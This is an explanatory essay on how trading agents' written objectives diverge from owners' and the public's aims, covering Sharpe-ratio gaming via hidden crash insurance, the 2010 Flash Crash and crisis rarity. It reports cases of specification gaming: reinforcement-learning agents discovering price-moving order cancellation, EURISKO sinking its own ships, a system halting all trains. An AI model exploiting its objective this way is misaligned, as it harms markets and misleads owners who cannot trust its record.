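# Misspecified objectives in automated trading agents and rare market crises

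## Trading agents, their objectives and what counts as misspecification

An automated trading agent is software that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. Some agents follow fixed rules written by a programmer, others learned their behaviour from data, and the newest take instructions in ordinary English. Each acts for an owner, the firm or person who bears the gains and losses, and pursues an objective that somebody put into the software. The objective is misspecified if it rewards behaviour that the owner or the public would reject. This fault can stay hidden through years of ordinary trading and then matter a great deal in a crisis, a rare period in which prices, liquidity and behaviour depart sharply from normal.

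### From data to order

A trading agent works in a loop. It takes in recent prices, the queue of buy and sell orders waiting at the exchange, and perhaps news and company accounts. It uses these data to compute a signal, for example that a share will probably rise over the next ten minutes. It then weighs the signal against the risk and the cost of trading to decide how much to hold, which is its target position. It sends the exchange an order for the difference between the target and its current holding. The trade changes the holding and possibly the price, and the loop starts again.

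An agent uses its objective to turn a signal into a position. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an outside member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, imagined a neural network that had studied all past price changes and all readable financial data until it could imitate the market. This network would still only make predictions. To trade, it would also need an account of its own risk, its profit and loss, and the limits at which it had to stop.

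Liquidity is the ease of trading a given amount without moving the price much. Market makers supply much of it by standing ready to buy and sell, and they earn the difference between their buying and selling prices. How much selling a market can absorb depends on speed as well as size. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) compares two bouts of selling in gilts, the British government's bonds. In autumn 2022 pension funds and insurers sold about half as much as hedge funds did in spring 2026 (about four-fifths as much, measured by sensitivity to interest rates), but they sold within a single week and overwhelmed the market. The hedge funds spread their sales over a month, and the market kept working.

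Leverage is trading with borrowed money. A fund with £10 million of its own and £40 million of loans can hold £50 million of bonds, five times its own money. If the bonds fall by 10%, the fund loses £5 million, half its own money, and its £45 million of bonds are now nine times the £5 million it has left. To return to five times, it has to sell £20 million of bonds into a falling market. This is a forced sale, one that a lender or a risk limit requires whatever the price.

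### Three ways of stating an objective

The oldest way to program a trading agent is with a fixed rule. For example, a programmer might have it buy when the average price of the last 50 days rises above that of the last 200, and sell everything if the holding loses 8%. The program does not maximise anything. The programmer weighed gain against risk beforehand, when choosing the two averaging periods and the 8% limit.

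In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, the owner supplies a numerical reward and leaves the software to find behaviour that increases it. A simple reward for trading looks like this:

reward(t) = x(t) × r(t+1) − c × |x(t) − x(t−1)| − λ × σ(t)² × x(t)²

Here x(t) is the position in pounds at time t, and r(t+1) is the return, the proportion by which the price changes before the next decision. Their product is the gain or loss. The middle term is the cost of trading, where |x(t) − x(t−1)| is the amount bought or sold and c is the cost per pound traded. In the last term, σ(t) is the estimated volatility, the typical size of the price swings, so σ(t)² × x(t)² measures how widely the gain or loss is likely to vary. The owner chooses the weight λ, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

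Suppose the agent has just bought £5 million of a share, the price rises by 0.5%, trading costs 0.05%, volatility is 1% a day and λ is one millionth. The gain is £25,000, and the charges are £2,500 for trading and £2,500 for risk, so the reward is £20,000. During training the agent tries many positions, often in a simulation built from past prices, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. Later rewards normally count slightly less than earlier ones.

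Even this short formula has consequences that its owner may never have considered. Ignoring trading costs, the position with the highest expected reward is μ / (2λσ²), where μ is the expected return. With an expected return of 0.1% a day and volatility of 1%, that position is £5 million. If volatility doubles and nothing else changes, it falls to £1.25 million, so the agent sells three-quarters of its holding. This selling follows from the squared term, even though nobody wrote an instruction to sell in turbulent markets.

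An owner can also give the objective to a large language model in words, such as "grow this portfolio steadily, avoid large losses, obey the law." The model can use a great deal of background knowledge to interpret these instructions, which a formula cannot do. But nobody can look up how much return the model will give up to avoid a given loss, or which aim it will put first when two conflict. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) that software with abstract, high-level goals is especially likely to rank those goals badly in circumstances absent from its training data.

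Some objectives are themselves learned in training. A person compares pairs of outputs and says which is better, and the developer adjusts the reward to match those preferences. Hall thinks this could help trading firms, since good rewards are hard to write, but he notes that the firm ends up with a reward function it does not know.

### Written, intended and public objectives

The written objective is the rule, reward or instruction the agent received. The intended objective is what the owner would want the agent to do in every situation, including those the owner has never considered. It isn't written down, and owners often discover parts of it only when something goes wrong. The public objective is the stability, fair dealing, liquidity and informative prices that regulators and society want from markets.

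Two gaps can open between these. The owner gap is the difference between the written and the intended objective. The risk term in the formula above is a proxy measure, a quantity used because it usually moves with what the owner cares about. The owner presumably fears ruin, and volatility usually rises with the danger of ruin. But a quiet market can precede a collapse, and the formula then applies only a small penalty to a position that could bankrupt the firm.

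The public gap is the difference between what the owner intends and what the public needs. An agent can do what its owner intends and still cause harm, because the formula has no term for anyone else's losses. These losses are externalities, costs that a trade imposes on others and the trader does not pay. If the agent's sales push down a price and force a leveraged fund to sell, the trading charge can include the worse price the agent itself receives, but the reward does not include the fund's loss.

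The public gap is narrow much of the time, arguably because traders who want only profit buy underpriced assets and sell overpriced ones, which moves prices towards fair value, as the public wants. Hall accepts this argument as roughly right for people who trade on value, but contrasts them with traders who study supply and demand. If an asset is already cheap but a large holder will clearly have to sell more of it, these traders sell too and push the price further below fair value. They harm the public while pursuing the same objective as the value traders.

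The public gap can also arise from one agent or from many. One agent may damage a market by itself, for instance by manipulating a price. In other cases the damage may come only from many agents selling at once, and inspecting any one of them would not reveal the problem because each behaves harmlessly on its own. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents responding to similar information could strain liquidity. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), this could happen even if every system worked as intended.

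### Regulator, firm and software

Economists call this kind of delegation a principal-agent relationship. An agent here is anyone, human or not, who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does and has to rely on incentives. Danielsson and Uthemann describe financial regulation in these terms. The supervisor is the principal, and it wants banks and funds to channel savings into investment without abusing clients or taking risks that end in costly crises. The firms are the agents, and they want to get on with running their businesses.

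The bargain between them is difficult for several reasons. Contracts are incomplete because no rulebook can cover every contingency, and nobody even knows what all the contingencies are. Risk is invisible until it materialises, so a supervisor who sees a large loss cannot easily tell misconduct from bad luck. Firms also know that governments back parts of the financial system, which tempts them to take risks whose worst losses taxpayers will share.

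When a firm automates its trading, it remains the regulator's agent but also becomes a principal, with software acting for it. The regulator's wishes then reach the software only through the firm's incentives and whatever the firm wrote into the reward. Danielsson and Uthemann expect current methods of managing banks to fall short here, because software has more ways than a human trader to act unseen. They ask how anyone would make such software take account of the harm it does to others. Their example is a deliberately created fire sale, a rush of forced selling, that ends in a bailout which benefits the firm and costs the public.

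The incomplete contract is the part of this analogy that carries over best. Danielsson and Uthemann treat misalignment in AI as a case of it, because nobody can fully specify what the software has to achieve. Contracts with human employees are incomplete too, but people bring general norms to work, such as not cheating or stealing, and firms try to hire those who follow them. In a reward formula, any consideration without a term has exactly zero weight. Language models fall somewhere in between, because they have learned from a great deal of human writing about how decent people behave.

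The analogy is weaker on motive. A human agent departs from instructions because of private wants, such as a bonus or an easier day. A program that maximises a formula has no such wants, so the owner gap comes only from how the formula was written. Fines and dismissals therefore influence the firm and its managers but not the software. Hall places responsibility on the firm and its managers, just as for a desk of human traders.

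### Faults of other kinds

Automated trading can lose money or do damage for reasons unrelated to a badly written objective. Distinguishing the causes is useful because their remedies differ. Hall separates model failure, in which a model does not do what its makers asked, from model misspecification, in which the makers realize they asked for the wrong thing.

Hall's example of model failure comes from image recognition. In 2014 researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. The task was well specified, but the network failed at it. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices could flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. A human overseer would find that harder to catch than a mislabelled panda, because the flip might reflect real information in the pattern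 of prices.

Hall illustrates misspecification with a thought experiment in which a factory owner tells a super-intelligent machine to maximise the output of paperclips and it converts the universe into them. Danielsson and Uthemann give a real case on a smaller scale. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO beat all its human opponents in a naval war game, partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre, which no human admiral needs to be told not to do. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three successive victories and finally told Lenat that he and his program were no longer welcome. Danielsson and Uthemann rightly present this as a program exploiting the letter of its objective. But Lenat wanted to win and did, while the organisers did not get the game about naval warfare they wanted, so the case illustrates the public gap much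 better than the owner gap.

Model failure and misspecification can be hard to distinguish in finance, because a reward often contains a forecast. Long-Term Capital Management, the American hedge fund that almost collapsed in 1998, measured its risk by value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small share of days. Hall notes that its calculations used no data from periods as volatile as 1987. Suppose an agent had to minimise such an estimate. If its written objective was to minimise the true risk of loss and it estimated that risk badly, that is a model failure. If the written objective was to minimise a figure calculated from a few calm years, the objective was misspecified, because the agent did what it was told.

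Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, because the owner means to do harm or does not care about it. In 2011 the American futures trader Michael Coscia used software he had commissioned to place large orders and cancel them within a fraction of a second. The large orders nudged prices towards the small orders he wanted to trade. A jury in Chicago convicted him in 2015 of fraud and of spoofing, the offence of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His program did what he intended, so there was no owner gap. The literal definition of misspecification would still cover it, because the public rejects such behaviour, but the term is more useful if it applies only where nobody chose the harm. Danielsson and Uthemann expect most malicious use of AI in finance to come from employees who are careful to stay within the law, which will make intent difficult to establish.

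Software faults can also cause large trading losses. The most famous case is that of Knight Capital, then one of the largest market makers in American shares, which accounts of out-of-control algorithms often blame on bad objectives. On 1 August 2012 the firm put new order-routing code into service, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, orders meant for the new code triggered a disused function, which kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A better objective would not have helped, because nobody at Knight had meant to run the old code that morning. A check on the installation or a hard limit on the firm's total position would have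 helped.

One way to sort a doubtful case is to ask whether the bad result would still occur if the software carried out its written objective without error. Knight would not have lost its money, and the image classifier would not have output "gibbon", so those were failures to carry out the objective. EURISKO would still sink its own ships, which means its objective was misspecified. Coscia's program would still deceive other traders, but its objective was not misspecified, because Coscia had paid for a program that did this.

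### Who lets software decide in late 2026

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned of a "market meltdown". According to The Next Web (2026), she was concerned about newer systems that pursue goals with far less human supervision, rather than the rules-based algorithms that have traded in markets for years.

Many established algorithms now include a machine-learned component. *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes firms in highly liquid markets that use decision trees and similar techniques to improve the predictions behind their strategies. Hall understood in 2024 that firms also used deep learning to look for new signals and then ran these through traditional, more predictable algorithms. In a Dutch regulator's survey he cited, machine learning was common among firms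 that trade with their own money, but it was mostly simple regression on recent trends, volatility and the balance of waiting orders. In all these cases a person still wrote the rule that turns the signal into a trade. The evidence on this group is descriptive, and some of it is two years old, which is a long time in this field.

Trading agents that decide for themselves appear to be rare. In April 2025 the committee saw no widespread use of autonomous AI trading models. A year later Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but that risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more of it. By July 2026 the Bank of England had evidence that trading firms were using more autonomous systems, mainly for research,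 coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks.

The most recent numbers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that answered in full used AI agents to support decisions that people still made. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on a *Financial Times* story, reports that fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The article also says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades.

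About 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2% means roughly two firms, and all the answers are self-reported. The levels of autonomy refer to agents in any part of the business, so a firm in the 22% may use its agent to handle customer complaints and not to trade. The survey covers firms under British regulation and leaves out, for example, a private investor abroad who connects a language model to a brokerage account. Most importantly, the percentages are shares of firms, so they do not show what share of trading, by value, comes from fixed algorithms, from learned signals or from agents that decide for themselves. A firm with a profitable learning agent also has little reason to publicise it.

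In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee noted that AI agents had grown more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control them, both individually and in groups. It also judged hedge fund leverage high by historical standards. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considers the use of such agents in important financial functions limited. With few of them operating in real markets, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements to study language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

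## How a written objective departs from what the owner wants

A trading agent can follow its instructions exactly and still ruin its owner. This can happen when its objective is a proxy measure that the agent can raise without making the owner any better off. The classic way to do this is to sell insurance against market crashes. It can also happen when the objective leaves out something that made little difference in ordinary trading, such as how far a large sale pushes down the price. The American "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of such an omission, although economists still disagree about how much of the crash the omission explains.

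### The Sharpe ratio and crash insurance

In 1966 the economist William Sharpe proposed judging mutual fund managers by the return they earned for the risk they took. His measure is now one of the most common in finance:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / volatility of returns

If a fund earns 8% a year on average, safe government bills earn 3% and the fund's volatility is 10%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Borrowing to double the investment doubles both the fund's return above bills and its volatility, so the ratio stays at 0.5. The ratio is therefore an attractive reward for a trading agent, because the agent cannot improve its score just by betting more.

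The Sharpe ratio's weakness is that volatility counts swings in both directions. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knew which companies would beat others in the same industry. Using American share prices from 1981 to 1999, they had this analyst bet on the better half of each industry and against the worse half. The strategy could not lose, and it gained about 64% a year in a typical industry. Yet its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 with money spread equally across industries, and not much more than 2.5 in utilities alone. The gains varied from year to year, and the formula treats an exceptionally good year as risk. A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the chance of very high returns.

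Options make this easy. A put option pays its buyer if a price falls below a set level, so it works like insurance, and the seller collects a premium. A call option pays if the price rises above a set level. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which pattern of gains and losses produces the highest possible Sharpe ratio without any skill. For each possible state of the market, i, the best return above the safe rate is

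x(i) = m + g × (1 − q(i)/p(i))

Here m is the average excess return, g is a positive scale factor, p(i) is the true probability of the state, and q(i) is the probability implied by the price of insurance against it. Suppose a crash has a 2% chance, but investors fear it so much that they pay for protection as if the chance were 5%. Then q/p is 2.5, the bracket equals −1.5, and the best strategy loses heavily in a crash. In calm states q/p is a little below 1, so the strategy makes a small, steady gain. A manager can approximate this pattern by selling both puts and calls, in unequal numbers.

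Andrew Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, showed how good the results can look. He simulated a fund called Capital Decimation Partners using actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. Starting with $10 million, it repeatedly sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The options lasted up to three months and covered falls of more than about 7%. The fund's capital and the exchange's collateral rules determined how many it could sell.

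| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund's one bad spell came in 1998. It lost 18.3% in August, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and 16.2% in September. It gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. An owner might well have concluded that the strategy could survive a crisis, although the index never fell by more than 8.9% in a month during those eight years, with months measured, as Lo did, from one option expiry date to the next. The economics blog Econbrowser explained that anyone who uses this strategy with leverage for long enough will eventually meet a fall that wipes out all the capital.

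Real investors have lost money this way. Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Its manager reportedly promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the relevant shares fell by more than 30%. Goetzmann and colleagues inferred from a newspaper account that the fund had been selling puts, and they say one investor, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million. The case shows that the Sharpe ratio can mislead an owner, but because a human manager chose and advertised the strategy, it doesn't show that software would find it by itself.

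### A strategy that usually looks perfect

A simple example separates the record from the risk. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in most months but has a 1-in-60 chance each month of losing 75%. Its expected monthly return is

(59/60 × 1%) − (1/60 × 75%) = −0.27%

The owner loses money on average. But the chance of going 36 months without a crash is (59/60)^36, or 55%, so more than half of three-year records contain no loss.

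| Crashes in three years | Share of records | £100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | £143 |
| One | 33% | £35 |
| Two or more | 12% | £9 or less |

An owner with a record from the top row sees steady growth and no volatility. From that record, the owner cannot tell this strategy from a safe one that pays 1% a month.

Selling crash insurance can be reasonable. Lo points out that reinsurers, who insure other insurers against catastrophes, take this kind of risk deliberately and hold reserves to match. They also charge enough to profit on average, unlike the strategy above. The objective is misspecified when it leads an agent to sell such insurance for an owner who does not know about it or would not want to sell it at that price.

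### How an optimiser finds such strategies

Lo describes selling puts as a trick that unscrupulous managers use to build an impressive record quickly. Software can arrive at the same strategy without any intent to deceive. An optimiser tries many strategies, scores each on past or simulated data, and keeps whatever scores best. Suppose the data cover three calm years. One candidate earns 1% a month above the safe rate by selling crash insurance, with a volatility of 0.5% a month. Another earns the same 1% through forecasting skill, with a volatility of 3%. Their yearly Sharpe ratios are about 6.9 and 1.2, so the optimiser chooses the insurance, which also scores higher than the 4.26 of the analyst who was never wrong. Because the data include no crash, the score does not reflect what the strategy would lose in one.

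Changing the formula does not necessarily help. The reward function in the previous section penalises risk directly, and the position that maximises it is μ / (2λσ²). This came to £5 million for an ordinary share with the figures used there. If the agent estimates μ and σ for the crash insurance from the same three calm years and λ is still one millionth, the position is £200 million. At the true odds in the example above, the expected return is negative and the agent should not sell any. The risk penalty has made matters worse because the agent sells more when estimated volatility is low. Institutions can make the same error without software. Lo warned that investors who divide their money according to measured risk can end up with unusually large holdings in funds like Capital Decimation Partners.

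Searching through more strategies makes the problem worse. Lo calculated that the luckiest of 30 funds with no skill will still show a Sharpe ratio of about 2 on average. An optimiser may compare thousands of strategies, and the winner's results are likely to come partly from luck and partly from taking risks that did not materialise.

The ratio also gives an agent a reason to change its behaviour partway through a record. Goetzmann and colleagues found that maximising it over time means increasing leverage after poor results, because larger bets later reduce the weight of the early results in the final figure. Many owners would presumably want less leverage after a bad start, but the reward includes no incentive to reduce it.

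A measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target, a general problem that economists call Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a second working paper, Goetzmann and colleagues (2002) applied this to investment and argued that a principal who judges an agent by a measure gives the agent an incentive to game it. The reward plays the same role in training, though no motive is involved. At first, a higher Sharpe ratio probably does reflect better trading, such as lower costs and a wider spread of investments. Once the agent has made those improvements, further gains may have to come from selling crash insurance.

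Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate this turning point in advance. In their account, a developer's formal objective never captures the whole intention, and training never satisfies even that objective exactly, because data and computing power are finite. Strong enough optimisation can widen the resulting gap until a higher score means a worse outcome. Their argument is theoretical and concerns general-purpose AI, and they conclude that developers should limit how hard they optimise such systems. For trading, the arithmetic above supports the weaker claim that an owner cannot tell from a calm record where the turning point lies.

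Learned traders provide similar but less direct evidence. In Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, the finance professor Wei Jiang describes simulations in which reinforcement-learning agents discovered, without being told to deceive anyone, that placing and quickly cancelling orders moved prices in their favour. Trial and error can therefore find a tactic its designers never wrote, but this tactic made money for the agents, so the simulations provide little evidence about harm to owners. The case for expecting software to sell hidden crash insurance rests mainly on the mathematics of the reward and on the record of human managers.

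### A measure that resists gaming

Goetzmann and colleagues also looked for a measure that a manager without skill could not expect to raise by such tricks. They published the result in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). It resembles an average of power utility, a standard way for economists to represent dislike of risk, over the whole history of returns. For monthly returns it can be written as

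score = ln(average of [(1 + r) / (1 + s)]^(1 − a)) / (1 − a)

Here r is the monthly return, s is the safe return, and a (greater than 1) sets how strongly the measure penalizes losses.

With a = 3 and, for simplicity, a safe return of zero, a month with a 1% gain in the example above enters the average as 1/1.01², or 0.98, while a month with a 75% loss enters as 1/0.25², or 16. Because the formula divides by a negative number, a larger average means a lower score. At the true odds the score is about −0.10, which is as bad as a certain loss of nearly 10% every month. The Sharpe ratio at the same odds is only slightly negative.

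Throwing away good outcomes never improves this measure either, since a higher return always raises it. But the score still depends on the history used to calculate it. On a three-year record without a crash, the strategy scores the same as a safe gain of 1% a month. Its average score over many possible records is strongly negative, so gaming the measure does not raise the expected score. An owner who trains an agent on a single calm record gets no benefit from that average. The measure corrects how the objective weighs a crash, but the training data must still include one.

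### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The selling program at the centre of the Flash Crash was much simpler than a learned agent. It followed a fixed rule that left out price. The main official account of the crash is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The report was released on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

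Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of American shares was down about 2.5%. In the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, buyers' waiting orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by the afternoon.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. At that rate the program would finish once about 833,000 contracts had traded, whether this took all day or a few minutes.

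The rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If trading doubled only because the same contracts were changing hands more often, the program would sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived. The program used volume as a proxy for liquidity, and no price term limited the damage when that proxy failed.

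High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. Together they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. The E-mini fell about 3% over those four minutes.

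Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading. They traded more than 27,000 contracts with each other and with other traders but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds to its low for the day, 1,056. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

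By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the rest by about 2:51 while prices were rising rapidly. The whole order took about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume.

The disorder lasted longer in individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether the data were wrong or some disaster had happened. Some market makers offered worse prices and others withdrew. Orders to sell at any price then traded against placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, give the example of Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51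 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The selling program's rule alone cannot explain this part of the crash, which came from many firms protecting themselves at once.

Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas company. According to CNNMoney (2010), the company said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the E-mini that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. The sale was expensive for the company too, which is good reason to believe the disruption was unintended. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined its trades, and Yueshen puts the excess cost at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. When the gap was widest, a buyer could get the E-mini for over 1% less than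 others were bidding for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

### How much the order explains

The size of the order alone cannot explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far a sale should move prices, using a formula that they fitted to about 400,000 trades in individual American shares and extended to the whole market. The formula predicted a fall of 0.61%, but prices fell 5.12%. They also estimated that sales this large should happen several times a year, usually without a crash.

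Kyle and Obizhaeva conjecture, from only five crashes, that prices fall further when the selling is faster. The Flash Crash and a sudden sale three days after the crash of October 1987 both produced much larger falls than the formula predicted, and prices recovered quickly. In 1929, when forced selling took weeks, prices fell by less than predicted. If they are right, the program's lack of a time limit may have contributed to the fall, along with its lack of a price limit.

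*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives a reason why speed would matter. It uses records of every E-mini trade, including the account behind it, for 6 May and the three days before. Short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale. The rest had to go to investors willing to hold them for longer, who need time to notice a low price and decide that it is genuine. High-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days, so a sudden change in their behaviour was not the cause. An earlier version by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The CFTC-SEC report drew partly on the first draft of the paper, so the paper is not fully independent of the official account.

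Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on broken links between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini when it is cheap and immediately sell SPY or the underlying shares, so someone selling the E-mini can indirectly reach buyers in those other markets. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same thing began to differ across markets seconds before the crash, a sign that arbitrage had weakened. A large seller could then reach only the buyers in one market. In their *Management Science* article, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this suggestive, and Yueshen says the true cause remains unknown.

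Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* says that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of trades like this one a year without trouble. That is hard to reconcile with the CFTC-SEC report, which found only two single-day E-mini sales as large in the previous 12 months. Accounts also differ on how blindly the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data firm Nanex believed it always waited for buyers to come to it, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half accepted the best price available. The program can keep lowering that minimum as the market falls, so limit orders don't set a minimum price for the whole sale.

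In 2015 American authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he did not intend to fill. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full record of waiting orders, timed to the millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, and judged it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. The data were consistent with the official explanation, a stressed market plus a badly executed order. Published SPY prices had also become increasingly out of date as the crash began, but the researchers could not tell whether this was a cause or a symptom. Nobody can rerun the day without the order, and outsiders do not have the code of the other programs.

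Much of this argument matters little to the owner, because the program would have kept selling even if something else had driven the buyers away. How much the program contributed matters more for judging the harm to everyone else.

It is also unclear what the missing term should have been. A price floor would have stopped the sale near the bottom and saved money, because prices recovered within minutes. But if prices had kept falling, the floor would have left the company without most of the protection it wanted. Whoever writes a floor into the objective has to choose between these risks before knowing whether prices will recover.

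### When owners notice

Owners often correct a bad objective quickly once it starts losing money. Jiang describes researchers who asked an AI system to design a railway with the lowest risk of collisions, and it stopped all the trains. Any operator would notice that fault within a day. Similarly, the owner of a trading agent whose reward ignores commissions will see the fault in its accounts almost immediately. Owners can correct an objective this way when the bad result comes soon and clearly follows from the objective, and when they can afford the loss.

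The seller in the Flash Crash could learn from its mistake, since the cost was visible within hours and was a few per cent of the order. But the company's earlier, slower sale suggests that it already had access to better methods, and that knowing about the risk did not ensure that its instruction on the day included it.

An agent that sells crash insurance is much harder to correct. Until a crash comes, the owner has more reason each month to trust the agent and perhaps to add money. Afterwards, there may be little left to manage. Owners can look at what the agent holds as well as what it earns, and Lo thinks that most sophisticated investors would recognise the plain version of the strategy. He therefore invented a second fund, which held 500 securities and no options. In one stock, which started at $40, the fund bought more shares as the price fell and sold as it rose. These trades reproduced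 the gains and losses of having sold a two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25, though to a casual reader they look like bargain hunting. An owner who bans options and inspects every position could still miss the risk.

The people responsible for checking may also have little reason to do so. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. They can still capture a sizeable part of the fees when the investor delays bonuses, claws them back or penalizes losses. Software collects no fees, so an owner who trains it directly on a measure that resists gaming avoids this problem. But the employees who choose the agent's reward may receive yearly bonuses, and under the strategy in the example they have a 55% chance of collecting three before the first loss.

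## Why rare crises leave flaws in an objective unseen

The usual way to look for faults in an objective before risking money is a back-test, which runs the agent on past market data to see how it would have traded. But a back-test over calm years misses the danger of selling crash insurance, just as training on those years does, and it misses any other fault that affects results only in a crisis.

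### Two objectives with the same score

Suppose an owner is choosing between two rewards for an agent that trades corporate bonds. One is profit minus trading costs. The other also subtracts a large penalty whenever the agent holds a bond it could not sell within a day. In ordinary markets the agent can always sell within a day, so the penalty is always zero. Every strategy the agent tries gets the same score under both rewards, so training produces the same behaviour and the back-test gives the same result.

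Over a long period, the average reward is

average reward = (1 − p) × average in normal times + p × average in crises

where p is the share of time that the market spends in crisis. The two versions differ only in the last term. In a history without a crisis p is zero and that term disappears, however large the losses in it would have been. A faster computer or a better learning method cannot bring it back, because neither adds any information about crises.

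Anyone who watches the finished agent trade has the same difficulty, because its trades on calm days are consistent with both rewards. Hall makes this point about a hypothetical agent that has learned to profit from instability, whose incentive to make a shock worse could stay hidden on any normal day.

People who fear a crisis, however, often show their caution in calm markets, for example by keeping spare cash. Software that expected crises would do the same, but an agent that formed its expectations from calm data does not expect a crisis and has no reason to prepare. A programmer can enter a crisis probability by hand, but the agent's caution then depends on that guess.

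### Counting crises

Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis one year in 43. Their figure comes from a database of banking crises. Its latest edition, *Systemic Banking Crises Database* by Laeven and Valencia (2026), lists 164 crises between 1970 and 2025. Counting borderline cases, 46 of these were in the 38 current OECD members, or about one per country every 46 years.

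If the chance of a crisis is 1 in 43 every year and the years are independent, the chance that a 20-year history contains no crisis is (42/43)^20, or 62%.

| Length of history | Chance of no crisis, at one year in 43 | Highest yearly rate compatible with no crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 89% | 45% |
| 10 years | 79% | 26% |
| 20 years | 62% | 14% |
| 43 years | 36% | 7% |
| 100 years | 10% | 3% |

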